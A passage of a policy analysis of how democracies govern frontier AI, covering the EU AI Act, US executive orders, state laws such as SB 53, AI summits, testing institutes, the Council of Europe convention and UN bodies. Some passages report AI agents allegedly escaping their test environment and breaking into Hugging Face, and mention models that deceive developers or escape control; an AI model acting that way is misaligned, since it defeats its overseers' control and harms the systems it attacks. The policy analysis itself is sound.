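Even then, the rule will cover only systems that somebody intends for this purpose. A campaign could instruct ChatGPT to argue for a candidate, but ChatGPT is intended as a general assistant. The ban on manipulation applies only where AI causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which a true but one-sided list of facts probably does not. The systemic-risk duties cover harmful manipulation by the largest models. But the British experiments showed that small models can be persuasive too, and they usually fall far below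 the computing threshold.

### How much control do voters keep?

Elected bodies authorised the Act, but they do not vote on the code or the technical standards. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the code made it optional for developers to consider some threats to fundamental rights and democracy. They called it undemocratic to narrow an agreed law like this. Companies also dominate the drafting of standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members of the committee responsible for them came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society.

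The Act limits how much this matters. The code is voluntary, and a court would judge a developer by the law the Parliament passed. Standards have more weight, because the Act presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the law. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the elected bodies still had time to insist on a more balanced committee.

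The Act gives regulators more of the information they need for informed debate than it gives citizens. Developers publish summaries of their training content but send their full risk assessments to the AI Office. The code asks companies to publish shortened versions only where this helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The scientific panel met in October to discuss models that escape control, and its members sign a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but voters cannot tell from the public record whether a developer's tests were good.

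Oversight is strong over companies and weaker over the Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules that let a company under investigation see the file and answer preliminary findings. The EU's courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A citizen who thinks the Office has been too lenient has hardly any way to challenge it in court. The Parliament can question the responsible commissioner, but its strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, which is far too drastic a response to one weak decision.

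The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend its law quickly. It took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, much less time than the original Act. However, only the Commission can formally propose a change, so a future Parliament that wanted to restore the old dates would have to ask the Commission for a proposal. This is a mild version of the agenda control in Dahl's story about the property owners.

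Voters in a single country have even less power. A law passes the Council if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, agree. An outvoted country must still apply the law, and its parliament cannot repeal it. To escape the AI Act completely, a country would have to leave the EU, as Britain did, and give up the single market.

### Regulating other countries' models

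Apart from Mistral's, nearly all the leading models that the Act covers come from the United States or China. The EU can influence what their developers sell in Europe because few of them want to lose its market. But a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own staff in California may not have placed it on the EU market, even if that model could break into a European company's systems.

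The Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, would also hurt Europeans. Hospitals and companies using the model would have to find a replacement, probably another American one, whereas a fine would do them little harm. The threat of withdrawal becomes less credible as more of them rely on the same supplier. Developers can also withhold models from Europe, as they have sometimes done over data protection law.

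The AI Office's right to examine a model works best when the developer cooperates. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic chose to offer its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the Office had any power to demand access. Developers now have a legal duty to provide access, but the Office has yet to test in court how far that duty applies to a laboratory abroad.

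The Commission has therefore renewed its push for international rules. Uuk's newsletter cites a *Financial Times* report that Brussels hopes for a global agreement now that the midterm elections have weakened Trump. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening for talks with the new Congress.

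## How has the United States done?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California, so American law can reach models they have not released, which European law often cannot. Congress could require tests during training, send inspectors into laboratories, or forbid companies to use a dangerous model even internally. But by early December 2026 it had passed no law on how companies train, test or release frontier models. Presidents have made federal policy by executive order, mostly asking for voluntary cooperation, while three states have passed binding laws.

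### Policy by executive order

President Joe Biden signed the first major federal measure on frontier AI in October 2023. His order required companies to tell the government when they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. He based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies for the Korean War. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reporting.

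Trump also governed AI by executive action. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) lists an AI Action Plan in July 2025, a federal AI programme called the Genesis Mission in November, and an order against state AI laws in December. None of these imposed safety duties on frontier developers.

The Trump administration took more interest in dangerous models after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. The May draft order was much weaker, since it was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. Trump still cancelled the signing,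 and San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reports that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

He signed a revised version without ceremony on June 2. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
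2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and companies can legally refuse to offer any access. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing one source, reports that David Sacks secured both the short window and the voluntary approach while others pushed for a mandatory one. Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had already left the White House. Later that month the administration put two Anthropic models under export controls, which critics said amounted to licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic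 crackdown*.

In September, as public fear of AI grew, Trump turned to voluntary promises again and signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of board members to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. It is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). In July 2023, seven companies had made similar promises to Biden about internal and external testing.

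### Congress and the fight over preemption

Binding federal rules would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) pointed out in June. Members have proposed many such rules. Republican Senator Josh Hawley supported Trump's order but wanted to make reporting and monitoring mandatory through a bill he had written with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of both parties introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

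The main obstacle has been preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, preemption replaces state rules with federal ones, while a moratorium temporarily suspends the states' authority and need not set a federal standard.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Supporters tried again that autumn to override state laws, but congressional leaders dropped the provision in December, Courier Newsroom reported. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, describes Republican governors defending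 their states' laws against the White House.

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), worked indirectly. It created a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones and deny some federal broadband money to the states that had them. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

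During 2026, two drafts tried to win over both parties by combining safety duties with provisions overriding state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft went further and would give developers a legal duty of care and the government power to stop unsafe releases, while also overriding state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

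Two weeks later the Senate talks were at a standstill. Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that no committee would act before the November election. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass by then was a weak one on electricity costs. Such a bargain is hard to reach because supporters of regulation would have to give up existing state laws in exchange for federal duties that a later administration might not enforce, and because both parties could hope for better terms after the election.

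### What three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

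New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban. Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

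| Measure | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | law, in force since January 2026 | publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | law, from January 2027 | publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | law, from January 2027 | similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
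| Federal order of June 2026 | voluntary | give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with strong cyber abilities |
| White House accord of September 2026 | voluntary | internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |

The federal measures cover some things that the state laws do not. California and New York lack the NSA's experts and classified information, and neither state requires a company to hand over a model before release. But only the states can punish a developer that does nothing. The accord and Illinois both provide for audits, but a company can drop the accord's external auditor whenever it likes.

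The penalties are small, however. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to the same amount for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, $1 million is 0.0025% of revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%. SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if somebody dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An attack that harmed only computers may therefore not count.

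California nevertheless sued over such an attack. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, took OpenAI to court in November over the Hugging Face break-in, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. OpenAI has not yet answered these claims at trial. California has no special power over unreleased models, but it sued within four months of the incident, while the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's written replies.

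### In defence of speed and uniformity

Executive action has advantages. Trump signed the June order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whereas the EU needed three years for its AI Act and Congress has yet to agree on anything. The president and vice president are also the only officials the whole country elects, so voters know whom to blame for a bad order. And a president can correct a mistaken order in a day.

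Much of the argument over the June order took place in private, between officials and an investor who no longer held a White House post. A congressional committee would have been slower, but it would probably have had to explain in public why the early-access period was 30 days rather than 90. Congress could keep most of the speed of executive action by authorising emergency measures in advance.

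The argument for uniform rules is stronger and partly democratic. In his December order, Trump objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that burdens start-ups, and to states regulating beyond their borders. Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, lists several articles in which he and Kevin Frazier argue that no single state should dictate national AI policy. Developers will rarely train separate models for California and Texas, so California's rules can affect Texans, who have no vote there. Lawyers already treat California's SB 53 as a de facto national standard, according to JD Supra.

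The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress had usually overridden state rules for earlier technologies only when state laws differed and the industry formed a national market, in which the savings from a single set of rules outweighed the benefits of local choice. Congress typically acted with support from both parties, after conflicting laws had begun to multiply, and rarely overrode all state rules in a field.

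The market for frontier models is largely national, but the three state laws on frontier safety seem to conflict little. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet New York's deadline and generally California's, and start-ups fall below the $500 million threshold. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is more convincing for rules on hiring software or chatbots, which differ more and affect many small companies.

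Courts have not been very receptive either to the complaint that state laws reach beyond state borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that sets housing standards for pigs, including those raised in other states, if their pork is sold in California. A federal judge has also refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to disclose what is in their training data, though xAI has appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

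Congress could meet most of the demand for uniform rules without weakening protection. The Center for American Progress suggests the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a national minimum and lets states go further. Developers would still face some variation between states, but every state would have at least the minimum rules.

### Company money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections. Also in February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

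These are early commitments, not final spending totals, but they suggest that opponents of state regulation started with far more money. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Targeting a bill's sponsor can discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws, even if the sponsor wins. Anthropic's donation does not remove the problem, because when developers fund both sides, voters hear about AI policy largely from groups that depend on companies that stand to gain from the result.

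The midterms gave no one a clear mandate on AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the headline issue, although the Democrats' victory in both chambers may prove a turning point for the industry. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and expectations of tougher rules may be one reason. A year earlier, senior Democrats had told Courier Newsroom that a national AI standard would be a priority for their first year if they won back the House. To pass one, they will still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

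### Voting on data centres

Voters decided one part of AI policy directly. On November 3, people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news outlet Capital B.

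Amodei thinks opposition to data centres is "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxieties about AI, Axios reported in June. If he is right, residents may have been voting on AI more broadly, since they had been offered no other vote on it. But higher electricity bills are reason enough to oppose a data centre. The results are also weak evidence of national opinion, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

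These votes are among the clearest examples of democratic control over AI anywhere, but a town that refuses a data centre still has no say over what the company trains in the next county. Trump still backs a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If many more towns refuse, though, developers could run short of sites, and national politicians would have to offer residents more than reassurance.

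### Can companies slow down together?

Leaders of some AI developers said in September 2026 that they would support slowing AI development. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. Companies could agree to slow down together without waiting for a law, but such an agreement might be challenged in court. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's AI business is now called, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

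The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, because several executives can hold the same opinion without conspiring. If the companies did agree, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, and the court replied that antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition is bad for the public. Private plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their damages.

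Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test methods or warn each other of attacks, but customers could still sue them.

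Companies may legally lobby together for a law that slows or pauses all of them, but they take a legal risk if they arrange a pause privately. That is frustrating if the danger is urgent and Congress does nothing. However, a private pact could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, and voters would have no way to change its terms or end it.

### How much control do American voters have?

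The three state laws easily pass the test of authorisation, since elected legislatures debated and voted on them. Federal policy passes only in part. Voters elected Trump, and Congress has given presidents broad powers over exports and national security, but Congress has never voted on what the government should do about a dangerous model at home. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the commerce secretary has instructed CAISI, the federal testing centre, to help industry develop voluntary standards.

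Public debate has been lively, but voters have had little information. SB 53 does let them read what a developer has promised, although companies can withhold trade secrets and security details. The NSA's threshold depends on classified tests, so outsiders cannot tell how many models it covers. Trump published the September accord only on the day he and the companies signed it.

Oversight differs between the states and the federal government. States can sue and fine developers, and Illinois will soon be able to use independent audits. Nobody can penalise a company for ignoring the June order or the accord. Congress can investigate both, and from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and summon witnesses without Republican consent. They could use those powers to find out which companies gave the government early access and what the government learned from it.

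Executive orders do poorly on the ability to amend or withdraw because only the president can easily change them. Trump revoked Biden's safety rules in a day, and the next president could revoke his just as quickly, but a majority in Congress that dislikes an order usually cannot overturn it without the president's consent. State laws are easier for voters to change through their legislatures, unless Congress preempts them. A three-year moratorium would at least expire on its own, while permanent preemption would last until Congress repealed it.

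The lack of a federal testing law also limits what the United States can promise other democracies. Trump could agree to share test results with Britain or Japan, but if a developer refused to hand over its model, he would have no law written to make it do so. A federal testing law would give Congress a say in such an agreement and make the American promise more reliable.

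## What have multilateral bodies delivered?

Since 2023, governments have set up or adapted five main international arrangements to deal with advanced AI. None can yet compel a developer or a government to do anything. They have mattered most where legislators wrote a voluntary idea into law, as California and the EU have done.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | governments and companies that the host invites | issue declarations and collect voluntary promises |
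| G7 Hiroshima Process | seven rich democracies and the EU; companies report if they wish | publish companies' answers through the OECD |
| Network of government AI institutes | nine countries and the EU | test models together and recommend methods |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, of which one has ratified | bind its parties, once it is in force |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all 193 member states | publish evidence and hold discussions |

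### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British and American governments each announced an institute to test models. The participants also backed a scientific report on the risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

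The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, would pose a severe risk without safeguards. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that China did not sign the Seoul declaration but did sign the statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

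The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement in Paris. They objected that it would slow innovation and did too little on security, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 brought almost everyone back together with a less demanding declaration. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. CEPA points out that the text does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that it also does not mention frontier AI, although Altman suggested at the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. The United States endorsed the declaration even though its delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI, which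 suggests that endorsement required little.

In Seoul, 27 countries promised thresholds, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains them. The United States, one of the 27, revoked its reporting rules for frontier developers eight months after the Seoul summit.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Oxford Martin School whose co-authors include Bengio, puts much of the blame on the summits' informal structures, improvised secretariat and agendas set by each host. It recommends a lasting secretariat, which could keep track of what governments promised at the previous summit, and two tracks of participation, so that a growing public event does not crowd out work on frontier AI. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) likewise considers the New Delhi summit too crowded, with officials expecting 250,000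 visitors, and recommends working out solutions in smaller settings first. Smaller settings would probably get more done, but they would include fewer countries and campaign groups.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the 2028 summit. If hosts continue to set the agenda, a government that voters cannot remove will decide what democracies discuss there.

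### Did companies keep their Seoul promises?

Companies also made promises in Seoul, where sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure severe risks and which ones it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

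The record on publication is mixed. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil-society tracker which found, after the deadline, that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, but not frameworks for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

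Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. The summit therefore led to at most nine new ones, and some of those nine companies might have written one anyway.

A published framework may not commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means known methods could have closed much of the shortfall.

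Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would decide. Several judged their own risks relative to their competitors', which would let standards slip across the whole industry. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers not yet identified. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

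These scores depend on demanding criteria, which Stelling's colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI helped design. The older industries also had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling's team graded documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests.

Anthropic, the highest scorer, has since changed its policy several times. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026 and four later revisions. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause that February, and critics organised by the Center for AI Safety attacked the decision in November. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. The Seoul commitments might have spared companies from pausing alone, since all the main rivals signed them, but nobody could penalise a company for breaking them.

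Legislators have since made parts of the promises enforceable. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their published frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires its signatories, which include Mistral, to give the AI Office a framework if they make the most advanced models. But the vague wording still protects companies, because a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break.

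The scientific report that began at Bletchley has also influenced lawmakers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among officials and experts in July. Participants said that California's rules on reporting incidents draw partly on the report, and that the report's main categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. Their remarks are anonymous and hard to check, but they suggest that the report, which has no legal force, has had wider influence than the summit declarations.

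### Asking companies to report on themselves

The G7 began its own work on AI at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. By October it had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that lists 11 actions, such as testing models before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' reports on how they apply the code. The first 20 were published that April, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

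Anyone can read the reports, and a journalist or a legislator's assistant can compare them because every company answers the same questions. But reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not check the answers. The reports can show that a company has a policy on model theft, for example, but they are poor evidence that the Hiroshima code changed that policy.

The G7's digital ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the new version uses more data sources, and that its backers also want companies to adopt the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Common categories would help because companies' totals can't be compared if one counts only attacks that cause damage and another counts every attempt. However, G7 leaders did not mention the process in any of the texts they adopted at Évian a few weeks later.

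### The testing institutes

The institutes that followed Bletchley formed a network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have jointly tested one of Meta's open models and, later, AI agents, partly to find out why two teams testing the same model can get different results.

Small choices in how a test is run can greatly change its result. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of its attempts. A team that allows one attempt will report 20%, while a team that allows ten and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds will report about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

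The network completed its first guidance on such questions in July 2026. The guidance, which is public, advises independent testers on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Alongside the guidance, Canada's institute argued for telling the public as much as possible about how evaluators test, while withholding sensitive details.

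In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The work seems to have changed less than the name, since the new name doesn't alter tasks such as measuring a model's ability to attack a computer network.

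The network cannot demand access to a model or block its release. A member can do so only if its own law allows it. EU law does, but the American institute relies on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. China is not a member, so the network has no Chinese partner for examining a model like Kimi K3 before release.

### A treaty with one party

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the five arrangements that can create legal duties. The organisation's member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan, according to Irish Tech News. Parties must assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and act to reduce them. Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty* adds that regulators may ban or suspend particular uses.

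The exemptions cover much of what matters about frontier AI. Governments do not have to apply the convention to national security or defence. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The convention applies in full to public authorities, but each party can choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists different choices so far: Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

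By late October 2026, more than two years after the first signatures, 21 countries and organisations had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from countries that belong to the Council of Europe.

The EU's ratification does less to bring the convention into force than it seems. It counts towards the five ratifications required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that only the Union should join, which for now rules out its 27 member states. That leaves 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. At least three of them must ratify,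 along with one more signatory from anywhere. If the last of these ratified on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Ratification has not changed any rules inside the EU, because the Union will apply the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other existing law. But once the convention is in force, a European Parliament that wanted to weaken the AI Act would have to keep to the convention's minimum standards or break an international commitment.

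The EU wants 27 votes in the body that will interpret the convention and consider amendments. That would give it a majority, 27 of 47, even if every other signatory joined. The parties have to adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any of them could block this. If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Commission should propose letting the member states join separately.

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024 under Biden. It has not ratified the treaty and is unlikely to do so soon, because the Trump administration rejects global AI governance.

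### Everyone at the United Nations

The UN set up separate bodies for scientific evidence and political discussion of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political body, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states met with companies, academics and campaigners.

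The panel's first report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also says that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. That may protect the panel's reputation, but it leaves the Dialogue, which decides very little, to answer the hardest question, which is how much evidence is enough to act on.

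More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions are not a survey of world opinion, but they suggest that governments at the meeting had different priorities from most of the campaigners, companies and academics there. Many poorer countries may reasonably see a lack of computers and engineers as a more immediate problem than dangerous models.

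The United States has limited its involvement. In February it and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the scientific panel, while 117 countries voted in favour, the Associated Press reported. In Geneva an adviser from the White House science office represented the United States and spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

The meeting's main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that this cannot bind the United States or China but could help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested a modest first target for 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Time is short because the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, although the panel has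 a three-year mandate.

### Did it help to have only democracies?

The G7 is the only one of these groups made up entirely of well-established democracies, and it agreed on its code of conduct in about five months. But it has only seven members, and its code is voluntary and requires no new laws, so shared values may not be the main reason it moved quickly. The institute network is mostly democratic but includes Singapore. The Council of Europe requires its members to be democracies and expelled Russia in 2022, yet Azerbaijan, where the same family has ruled since 1993, is still a member. The Council's convention has progressed more slowly than any of the voluntary arrangements.

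Disagreement among democracies has hindered agreement at least as much as disagreement with autocracies. In Paris, China signed, and the two countries that refused were both democracies. In New Delhi, China, Russia and the United States all endorsed the same text. These cases suggest that what a text requires and whether the United States supports it affect agreement more than the countries' systems of government.

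Leaving democracies out has not produced strong commitments either. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and some considered it to be for show.

The United States and China have also been talking directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, both governments confirmed that they would hold official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep the most capable models away from "nonstate actors". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for modest expectations. They propose that technical experts regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining over chips or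 limits on development. Each country would act because it thought doing so made sense, regardless of what the other did.

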